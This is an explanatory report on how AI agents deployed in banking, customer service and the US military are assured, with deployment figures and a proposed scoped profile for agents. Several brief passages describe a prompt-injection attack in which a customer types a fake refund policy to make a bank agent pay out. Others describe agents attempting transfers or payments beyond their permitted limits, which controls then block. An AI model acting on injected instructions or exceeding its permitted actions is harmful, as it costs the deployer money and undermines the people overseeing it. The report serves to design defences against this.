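# Safety assurance for AI agents in service: finance, customer service and defence

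## AI agents in service, and what it means to assure one

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools or physical effectors. Agents now in service draft credit assessments at banks, answer customers and change their records, and process information on military networks. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that an agent in service stays within stated limits. Testing is one way to gain that confidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also includes audit and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among assurance activities.

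### Chatbots, scripts and weapons

The closest thing to an official definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take discretionary actions. The request covers systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. A chatbot can explain how to dispute a bank charge, leaving a customer or clerk to act on the explanation, whereas an agent can reverse the charge itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 30 widely used agents, points out that agents can therefore do harm directly, while chatbots often do harm through a person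 who acts on their output. One product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT, for example, answers questions and acts on websites from the same window, and users may not foresee which of their requests will trigger a real action.

Conventional automation also acts on the world. A bank's overnight program can run unsupervised and reverse every duplicated charge it finds. But a programmer wrote its rule for duplicates in advance, while an agent's model works out the next step from the text it receives, including complaints that no programmer foresaw. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, draws the same contrast in trading, where older software executes orders narrowly and an agent can devise and adapt a strategy. That flexibility is the reason to buy an agent, but it also makes the agent hard to check. An engineer can read the duplicate-charge program and list its branches. An agent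 can take different sequences of steps from the same starting point, as Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing*, so passing a test once does not guarantee that it will pass again.

US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon does not have to contain a language model, since a radar, a tracking computer and fixed rules may be enough. A language-model agent that summarises reports on a military network is not a weapon, though a bad summary could mislead the people who plan a strike. Autonomous weapons and agents of this kind fail in different ways and fall under different rules, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other.

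### A bank's fee-refund agent

Suppose a bank puts an agent in the chat window of its app. The agent reads the signed-in customer's accounts, answers questions about them, and refunds fees of up to $50 without approval. It passes larger refunds to a member of staff. Even this modest agent handles private data, deals with the public and pays out money.

A customer asks why she paid a $35 overdraft fee. Software passes the AI model her message and a description of the functions it can request. The model outputs a request to look up her recent transactions, and the software runs the look-up and passes back the result. The model may then output a request to refund $35, which the software sends to the payment system. The model only takes in and produces text, and other components carry out the actions it requests.

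The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model tools and information, applies rules and records what happens. A tool is a function that the model can call, here the look-up and the refund. A credential is the key or token that gives a tool access to another system and determines what it may do there. The look-up tool's credential might give access to one customer's account or to every account in the bank. A deployment is one agent as an organisation runs it, with its model version, tools, credentials, settings and accountable owner. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, adds the hosting environment and the date of the configuration. The date matters because a new model version or a wider credential can let an agent exceed its old limits without anyone at the bank deciding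 to take more risk.

Several firms usually supply these parts. Almost all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and many businesses build on another company's platform. In that case, neither the platform's owner nor the business can vouch for the finished deployment alone because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, the owner cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

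### Why a good result for the model leaves the question open

Suppose the developer reports that its model interprets fee policies correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. If the bank attaches only the look-up tool, 100,000 requests a month will produce about 500 wrong explanations. If it also attaches the refund tool, the same 500 errors could cost it up to $25,000. If it gives the agent a credential for general payments, the $50 ceiling no longer limits the loss. The model and its score are the same in all three cases. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage. Hsu and colleagues likewise hold that an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

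An agent's risk also depends on who can write the text it reads. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which reports on a workshop of about 140 experts, sorts agents by whether their tools can only read, write within limits or write freely, and by whether their environment is trusted. The fee-refund agent writes within limits in an untrusted environment, because any customer can type into the chat window. A customer might enter a fake bank policy that grants every customer a $50 refund. Planting instructions in text that a model will process is called prompt injection. A read-only agent might repeat the false policy, but the fee-refund agent might also pay the $50.

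Read-only access can still cause harm. If the credential opens every account, the agent can mistakenly disclose one customer's balance to another. Hsu and colleagues therefore record data sensitivity as a separate risk, alongside the actions the agent may take.

Component tests can also miss faults in the sequence of actions. The look-up and refund tools may each pass every test the bank runs, but if the payment system is slow and no confirmation comes back, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. Mirto and colleagues call the whole run of states and actions a trajectory. They argue that validation has to address trajectories in context because testing each tool in isolation can miss bad ordering, unsafe intermediate states and failed recovery.

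Most published evidence falls short of this. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of their 30 products had system cards (developers' safety reports) written for the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. They relied on public documents and correspondence up to the end of 2025, so unpublished tests may well exist, and a bank negotiating a contract can ask for them. Even so, a vendor's tests cover the vendor's configuration, which may differ from the one the bank uses.

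Results for the model still matter. A flaw in a widely used model turns up in every agent built on it, so a bad result can be enough to reject a deployment, though accepting one always requires more evidence than a good result for the model.

### Claim, evidence and expiry

"Is this agent safe?" is too vague a question to test. Engineers in other fields instead write an assurance case, an auditable argument that evidence supports a particular claim in a particular context. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains for automated vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the components of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds.

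A claim about the fee-refund agent might be that, until the end of next month, with this model version and these two tools, and serving signed-in retail customers, it will refund no more than $50 on any fee and pay only into the customer's own account. Hsu and colleagues want such a claim to specify how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and what contains it, so that a test can contradict each part. A $60 refund would refute the claim, as would finding that the agent's credential permits payment into someone else's account, even if the agent has never attempted one.

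The evidence needs the same precision. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, an assurance requirement must state the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. The tests must run on the assembled system, through the connections it will use in service. According to the framework, an overall accuracy score can also hide a small set of unacceptable errors. Hsu and colleagues address this with "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that no average can offset. For example, an agent that settles 98 per cent of its chats would still fail if it paid one refund to the wrong person.

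A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. A record of operation without such harm could hardly establish that on its own. If *p* is the chance of harm in one three-month period, the chance of *n* harm-free periods in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000, which for a single agent means some 7,500 years. Confidence at that level has to come mostly from reasoning about what the controls make impossible or unlikely, with evidence for each step. The RobotCorp case concludes only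 that someone could make the case once the controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives.

More evidence does not always help, either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions against pooling results without checking for common causes of failure. If two tests of the refund agent rely on the same faulty payment log, the second test adds almost no evidence.

An assurance claim is valid only while its conditions hold. Hsu and colleagues give each claim a validity period and a list of changes that void it, such as a model update that could alter tested behaviour, a more consequential type of action or the removal of a critical control. Their sample claim for a coding agent lasts one month or until any material change, whichever comes first. This requires someone to notice the change. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*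 (2026) proposes a map of everything the agent depends on, a minimum standard of readiness, and checks that run on a schedule and after relevant changes. It aims to catch operational failures early, not to prove an open-ended agent correct. There is little research on expiry. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 dealt chiefly with behaviour and 14 with validity over time.

Researchers disagree on whether evidence from one deployment can be used for another. The method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) permits no transfer. Hsu and colleagues accept vendor assessments and reusable component results as inputs, but require a separate claim for each deployment. The stricter rule is safer but expensive for a bank with hundreds of similar agents. The looser one seems workable only if the bank retests whatever differs between two deployments,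 including how the shared parts behave together.

### Where the form of argument came from

Aviation made heavy use of safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They later became standard in the automotive, aerospace and military industries, according to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020). That paper cites the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire as disasters in which the safety documentation was substandard. Plain text had weaknesses, so engineers adopted structured notations that set out each claim with its supporting argument and evidence.

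*DesCert* (2022) recounts the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, an aircraft that had a safety case. The investigation found faults in both the refuelling system and the safety case, and a properly executed case would have prevented the loss. *DesCert* concludes that designers should avoid features for which no efficient safety argument exists. For example, a short argument is enough for a payment system that rejects every refund above $50, whereas a written instruction telling the model to stay below $50 would need a long and probably unconvincing one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* concedes that hard evidence that safety cases work is scarce in any industry, though most practitioners consider them effective.

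### Five layers of assurance

Hsu and colleagues distinguish five layers at which people seek assurance about agents.

| Layer | Question | Who stands behind the answer | For the fee-refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or product | Does it perform and behave well on defined tasks? | Developer, vendor or benchmark body | The developer's scores on customer-service tasks |
| Institution | Does the organisation manage AI risk through sound processes? | Board, senior management, auditors | The bank's policy on unapproved refunds |
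| Deployment | What may this agent do, within what limits, and how good is the evidence? | Accountable owner, sometimes an independent assessor | Tests with the agent's real tools and credentials |
| Identity | Which agent is this, and on whose authority does it act? | Issuer of the credential | The payment system's check on who is calling |
| Single action | Should this action go ahead now? | The operator's control software | The block on a $60 refund |

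Assurance at one layer does not carry over to the next. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers a bank's management system but not how any particular agent behaves. A correctly identified agent can still refund the wrong fee. Software that blocks a $60 refund protects the bank's money at that moment, but a regulator or customer cannot learn from it what the agent may do in general.

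The layers can pass information to one another. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that handles payment exceptions and has no authority to move funds. If it tries to make a transfer anyway, the control software blocks and logs the attempt. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends its claim about the deployment until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

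They think the deployment layer is the one that lacks a standard, testable instrument. They have an interest in that diagnosis because they are proposing such an instrument, but it is consistent with the shortage of agent-specific evaluations that Staufer and colleagues found. The proposal is at an early stage, since its first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words.

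## How widely agents are deployed, and with how much autonomy

Published figures on AI agents count different things. Suppose two million customers have a bank's app, which includes an agent that refunds fees. In one month, 40,000 of them open a chat, and the agent pays 3,000 refunds without approval. The bank could truthfully report one agent, two million customers reached, 40,000 conversations or 3,000 refunds paid without approval. Only the last figure measures how much the agent does on its own, and deployers rarely publish it.

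*Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques* (Anand and Bautzer) reports that a KPMG survey in June 2026 found 51 per cent of banks testing agents. Because the survey counts firms, it gives equal weight to a bank whose one agent drafts emails and a bank whose thousand agents send payments, and "testing" includes pilots that may never reach a customer. According to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), all the major US banks now run agents in areas including wealth management, payments and transactions, though the article gives no volumes.

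### Finance

OpenAI (2025) reported in a customer case study that 20,000 employees were "actively building AI agents" at BNY, a US bank that safeguards and administers assets for other institutions. This is one of the largest such figures in banking, but it comes from a company that sells models to BNY. It also doesn't show how many agents the employees built or how often anyone uses them. At first, employees could build agents only for themselves on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform. BNY later let certain teams and roles share an agent with up to ten colleagues, so many of the agents probably have only a few users each.

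Other counts of BNY's builders differ. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* (2026) reports that more than one in three employees have built an agent, while PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (April 2026) reports that more than half are actively building them. Forrester's numbers imply a staff of a little over 50,000, so 20,000 builders would be just under 40 per cent. The higher share in April could reflect growth, a looser definition of building, or both.

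BNY also has a second, much smaller group of agents, which it calls digital employees. Each has a login, an email address and a human manager. These agents matter more for assurance because a mistake by one could affect a client's payment, whereas a mistake by an employee's private summarising tool would usually mislead only its user. In June 2025 the bank had two types, one that found and patched weaknesses in software and one that validated payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. By October that year it had more than 100 agents at work, the chief executive told investors in a call covered by PYMNTS's *BNY Accelerates Deployment of AI Solutions and Agents* (2025). By April 2026 it had about 140 digital employees, but BNY has not said how many payments they handle.

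In August 2026 DBS, Singapore's largest bank, began giving credit-assessment agents to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, after a pilot with 150 employees, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents perform more than 70 tasks, pulling together annual reports, industry research and internal records for assessments of corporate borrowers. DBS aims to cut the time spent on this work by almost a third, WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026) reports. The 1,500 figure includes everyone who receives the agents, whether or not they come to rely on them.

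UBS employees were using more than 12,700 personal agents in their daily work by the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026). This is a better measure of use than a count of people who build agents, but a personal agent could do anything from tidying notes to preparing a trade. Other agents send UBS's financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for instance when a client's annuity is about to mature and the money needs reinvesting. That figure counts outputs rather than agents.

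Stripe, a payments company, reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to software) each week after human review, a figure cited by Hsu and colleagues that is closer to a count of finished work. Knowing how many changes the reviewers rejected would help in estimating how often the agents make mistakes.

Several of the most ambitious uses in wealth management are still pilots or plans. Morgan Stanley, which already has agents that help its advisers, told Anand and Bautzer that it would start testing assistants that talk to clients at any hour by the end of summer 2026. JPMorgan has begun piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Because Smart Cash would move customers' money itself, its limits and error rate will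 matter far more than the number of people enrolled.

### Customer service

The figures for customer service are larger because they count customers. DBS has two virtual assistants, Joy for businesses and digibot for individuals, which reach more than 10 million customers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan (Mitchell, 2026, *DBS adds agentic AI to virtual assistants for customers*). *DBS Turns Virtual Assistants Into Banking Agents* (finews.asia, 2026) reports that the bank expects more than one million conversations a month. That is about one conversation a month for every ten customers, so the 10 million figure reflects availability far more than use.

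Most of those conversations probably involve no action by an agent. According to Mitchell, business customers in Singapore can now have Joy complete certain tasks in one chat, while the upgrade to digibot consisted of generative AI features across the three markets. DBS (2026) lists refunds, fee waivers and remittances among the subjects its customers can raise, but a count of conversations does not separate the waivers an assistant granted from those it only explained how to request.

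DBS also reports that Joy's active users in Singapore rose 61 per cent in the first half of 2026 and customer satisfaction rose 17 per cent, while calls and emails to its service centres fell. These self-reported results suggest that customers find Joy useful. Calls and emails may have fallen because Joy solved customers' problems, but some customers may have given up. To distinguish between the two, a bank would need to publish the share of cases closed without staff involvement and the share that customers later reopened or staff had to correct. The closure rate alone is not enough, because an assistant that makes staff hard to reach could have a high rate without solving customers' problems.

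### The Pentagon's office tools

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The department adopted an "AI-first" strategy the following month, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) presents the platform's growth as part of that shift. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

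GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). More recently, a senior official claimed that it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly use is more informative than a running total, which includes people who logged in once and never returned.

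Officials have not always distinguished daily users from everyone who has ever used the platform. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). According to the CDAO, just over 1.6 million people in total used GenAI.mil in its first six months. If both figures were right, more than 90 per cent of the people who had ever tried the platform would have been using it daily. Michael's figure was more likely a running total.

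All these figures include people who only chat with a model. The most useful data on building agents come from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Agent Designer, a Google tool on the platform, writes an agent from a user's plain-language description of a task. In its first five weeks, to mid-April 2026, people used it to build more than 103,000 agents and ran more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. An official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week.

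At that rate, the average agent ran fewer than twice a week. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, most of the others must have hardly been used. The total works out to an average of more than 220,000 sessions a week since the launch, so weekly use had apparently fallen since the early weeks. At most 180,000 people a week were using an agent, and fewer if anyone used one more than once, on a platform that had passed a million users in little over a month.

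Later counts of agents are less precise. The CDAO mentions "hundreds of thousands" in the platform's first six months, while its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000 at an event covered by Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. His figure may have been the one from April. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims more than half a million. That figure comes from the supplier and counts all agents created, including those since abandoned.

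Most of the examples are office work. The agents draft reports on lessons learned from an operation, or estimate the resources that an operation will need. Others describe images or analyse financial data. Google Cloud lists meeting notes, award nominations and project checklists. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes the agents as narrow assistants for particular tasks. Some barely qualify as agents, because they leave every action to the user, so the total of half a million overstates the number of systems acting on military networks. These assistants can still do harm if an officer relies on a bad estimate.

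GenAI.mil is authorised for unclassified work, including sensitive material that is not public. Stanley plans to extend it to higher classification levels. That would increase the risk even if the number of users stayed the same, because an agent's mistakes could expose or distort more sensitive information.

### Cyber agents and weapons

Army Cyber Command's agents do more consequential work. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington to develop agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it was planning agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference that the command was applying these abilities to missions to run, defend or attack networks, MeriTalk (2026) reported. He did not say how many agents it had. Their number would be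 a poor guide to risk even if the Army published it, because a dozen agents with access to a live network could pose more risk than thousands that draft award nominations.

The Army also wants to build agents, through Project Griffin, that detect malicious activity on its networks and act against it within limits set by human operators. More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army was preparing to announce awards to two of them. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, called autonomous response something "we haven't done", so Project Griffin is planned rather than in service.

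These figures exclude autonomous weapons, and the number of people using GenAI.mil doesn't indicate how many such weapons the armed forces have. Language models could, however, come to be used in connection with weapons. Vincent reports that Anthropic's Claude is absent from GenAI.mil after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the freedom to put any model it bought to any lawful use.

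### What people still do

Forrester considers most deployments that firms call agentic "agentish at best", meaning a language model with written instructions and a few tools. Firms' own descriptions of their deployments mostly support this view. People remain involved in nearly every case, though at different points in the work.

| Deployment | What the agents do | What a person does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
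| DBS credit assessment | Produce a first draft of a credit memo | Reviews the draft | WealthBriefingAsia |
| GenAI.mil staff work | Draft reports and estimates | Should review the draft before submitting it | Breaking Defense |
| Stripe software | Write changes to code | Reviews each change before it takes effect | Hsu and colleagues |
| BNY digital employees | Repair payment instructions and code | Reviews the agents' work | ABA Banking Journal |
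| Army Cyber Command | Fill roles in cyber teams | Stays "in the loop" on all work, with daily checks | MeriTalk |
| UBS wealth management | Carry out trades and complete transfers | Decides on the transaction with the client beforehand | Anand and Bautzer |

At DBS, on GenAI.mil and at Stripe, the agent's work has no effect until a person accepts it. BNY's chief executive described its digital employees as autonomous agents whose work human employees review, according to ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025). The patching agent of 2025 had to ask a manager for approval, but BNY has not said publicly when employees review payment repairs. The timing matters because a review can prevent a loss only if it happens before the money leaves.

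At UBS, an adviser and a client first agree on a transaction, and the agents can then place the trades and complete the transfers. The adviser's decision does not prevent an agent from entering the wrong quantity or choosing the wrong account. UBS and DBS can both say that a human makes the decision, but the human at UBS may not see the agent's work before it takes effect, whereas the human at DBS does.

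Bank of America says a human should approve money leaving an account when customers use their own agents, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). An outsider could in principle check compliance with this rule because it covers a type of action. "Human in the loop" is harder to check because it can mean approval of every step, approval of a batch, or a conversation at the end of the day.

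Time savings offer indirect evidence about autonomy. A Pentagon team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another of its agents cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to a later MeriTalk article. Any check by a person was either very short or left out of the 90 seconds, in which case the process takes longer than reported. The team leader chose to present these results, so they probably reflect the better cases, and neither figure measures how often a person changed the agent's output.

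### The missing count

Few deployers publish how many consequential actions their agents take without approval, which makes incident reports hard to interpret. If two banks each disclose ten mistaken payments in a year, but one bank's agents made a thousand payments without approval and the other's made a million, the first bank's error rate is a thousand times higher. A bank that reports no mistakes may have excellent controls, or it may give its agents very little work.

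Even counting agents can be difficult. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they have in production and what those agents may do. On Stripe's platform, a single agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continually create and alter agents. Observers might count that as one agent or as several hundred. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms. Counting actions instead would avoid the problem, since each payment would count once however many agents took part in it.

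Some banks should already have the data. BNY's head of applied AI told Forrester that the bank can audit every action a digital employee performs and that it logs the reason for each one. A bank with such logs could publish the number of payments its agents changed, the share that a person approved beforehand and the share that staff later reversed. It may have commercial reasons not to, and detailed figures could help an attacker, but its regulators could ask for the figures in confidence.

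Agents that customers bring from outside are harder to count. Charles Schwab, a US brokerage, blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). This is a rare public count of agents attempting a consequential action, but it includes only the attempts that Schwab detects. A bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer. Wells Fargo permits such agents at the customer's risk and disclaims any duty to monitor them, so it may never know how many of its customers' payments are made by agents.

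## Stating what an agent is allowed to do

If a test starts before anyone has written down what the agent is allowed to do, the tester has to invent the limits. For example, if the fee-refund agent returns a $40 fee that the bank had charged correctly, she can't tell whether it has failed until she knows whether the bank allows goodwill refunds. If the agent then answers a question about mortgages, she needs to know whether mortgages are part of its job.

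MLCommons (2025) put a similar case to researchers and companies, asking what evaluations a manager would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. Its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system, the Financial Stability Board, gives part of an answer, arguing that agents "need to be scoped to be measured". Two US banking associations want something similar and have asked NIST for a voluntary "nutrition label" for agents, with a standard set of facts and an extra layer for riskier uses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

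In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues proposed the Agent Reliability Profile, a detailed attempt at such a label. In this short signed record, a bank states what one deployment may do and how good the evidence is that the agent keeps to it. An earlier proposal from MLCommons (2025) rates products on a "maturity ladder" according to the reliability thresholds they meet for a particular task. A profile applies to a deployment instead, so the bank's own configuration sets the limits.

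### The four axes

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier. O is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, data, users and tasks the bank intends the agent for. A⁺ is the set of permitted action classes, and A⁻ is the set of prohibited ones. C is the control envelope, meaning the restrictions, approvals, records and recovery measures around the agent. The two action sets count as one axis, so there are four axes.

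A test can contradict the claim on any axis. For example, the claim about O fails if the agent continues after a conversation has left the agent's domain, and the claim about C fails if a control described in the bank's documents is missing from the running software.

The autonomy tier combines what the agent does with who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
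|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person performs the task | Nobody needs to | Drafting a summary of an earnings call |
| T1 | Assists with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafting one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving each material action | The person | Filling in a loan application, with a pause before each change to a system |
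| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a defined hazard arises | A person, after a handoff | Closing low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalating others |
| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Approving or declining card payments within milliseconds |

A deployment has the status U, for "unprofiled", if its limits or its fallback are unspecified. The tier depends on practice as well as settings, so a T2 agent whose reviewers approve everything by reflex counts as T3. A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent with unreliable human backup.

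The operational design domain also covers the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance, from mortgage origination to insurance claims, and expect the list to grow. They also want to test whether an agent can detect that it has left its domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse an instruction to act on a margin call (a broker's demand that a client put up more money).

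Their twelve action classes run from actions with no side effects to actions that extend what the agent itself can do.

| Class | Action | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Yes |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
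| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | With difficulty |
| A8 | Make a bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | No |
| A10 | File with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | No, and it increases other risks |
| A12 | Delegate or create other agents | It multiplies what agents can do |

If we judge risk only by the action, an agent that reads records unsupervised is less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses a similar example in its November 2026 framework for examiners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that, in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose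 more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts. Reading looks harmless in the table partly because Hsu and colleagues exclude data leaks and theft through security flaws.

The control envelope has up to six layers, with a total of 55 named controls. In the model layer, the agent might refuse requests outside its job. The tool layer includes narrow credentials and caps on transactions, and the harness layer includes approvals, logs and spending budgets. The environment layer separates test systems from live ones and lets staff roll back changes. The other two layers apply only to groups of agents and to agents built on a shared platform.

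Testers need to test the layers together because each catches different failures. If the model misreads the fee policy and requests a $500 refund, a $50 cap in the payment system stops it. But if the model refunds the same $40 fee twelve times, each payment is under the cap, and the bank loses $440 on the eleven extra refunds unless another control limits the number of refunds or their total.

### A profile for the fee-refund agent

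Using these axes, the bank might write the following profile.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The agent in the app's chat window, with a named model version, the look-up and refund tools, and the head of customer service as its owner |
| T | T3. It handles fee questions alone and hands over to staff when a refund exceeds $50, when a payment is unconfirmed or when it is unsure |
| O | Questions in English about account fees from signed-in retail customers in one country |
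| A⁺ | A1 to A4, A7 (replies to the signed-in customer) and A8 (refunds) |
| A⁻ | A5, A6 and A9 to A12 |
| C | A credential for the signed-in customer's account only, a $50 cap and a limit of one refund per fee in the payment system, and a log of every tool call |
| Floors | No attempt to pay another person, no disclosure of another customer's data, and a minimum score for recognising questions outside the domain |
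| Validity | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls |
| Out of scope | Business customers, other languages, loans, and any looser set of controls |

The $50 limit appears under C because the action sets cannot express it. They put a $45 refund and a $4,500 refund in the same class, so a reader who looked only at A⁺ would miss the most important restriction on the agent.

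Whether a refund belongs in A8 is also debatable. The bank can take back a mistaken credit while the money is still in the customer's account, so the refund is partly reversible. But the draft puts "payment execution" in A9, and another bank might reasonably choose that class. The choice affects later checks. If the bank has listed refunds under A9 and later gives the agent a tool for general payments, the tool adds no new class, and only the rules about changes to tools and controls would catch it. Hsu and colleagues expect disputes over borderline actions and list the consistency of reviewers' classifications as an open research question.

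### Evidence, floors and levels

The issued profile adds four things to the scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with each entry marked as measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a signed document or simply vouched for. F is the set of floors, V gives the validity period and the changes that end it, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method.

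In the draft's sample profiles, floors (conditions that good average performance cannot offset) cover attempts as well as completed actions, so the refund agent would fail if it tried to pay a stranger, even if the payment system blocked the payment. Such an attempt is a warning that only one control prevented a loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to keep floors separate from average performance. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which included consistency between runs and limits on the severity of errors.

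*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) treats compliance with an agent's "operational envelope" as all-or-nothing. A run complies only if every action is permitted, every state lies within the agent's domain, and every required condition and regulatory rule holds throughout.

Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence at three levels. At Level 1 (asserted), the bank compiles its own documents and settings into a profile, which a named owner signs. Nobody runs the agent, but compiling the profile can still expose a conflict, such as a policy of read-only access alongside a credential that can write. At Level 2 (validated), the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 (verified), a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests, although Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify. A separate flag marks agents that an assessor has also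 run in a shared test environment, where results are comparable between banks.

The level can differ from axis to axis. Suppose an independent assessor has tested the refund agent's permissions and controls, the bank has tested the domain itself, and the bank merely asserts that handoffs to staff work. In the order autonomy tier, domain, actions and controls, the levels are

L(P) = (1, 2, 3, 3)

The headline level is the minimum, so this profile is at Level 1. Reporting the average, 2.25, would hide that nobody has checked whether staff respond when the agent asks for help. The bank can also use the minimum to decide where to spend its money. Another independent test of the $50 cap would leave the headline at Level 1, while the bank's own test of the handoffs would raise it to Level 2.

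The draft leaves the choice of level to the bank, a standards body or a regulator. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* is stricter, requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each increase in autonomy. This is a design rule, and the framework does not prove that any particular pass mark is high enough.

### When the model or the tools change

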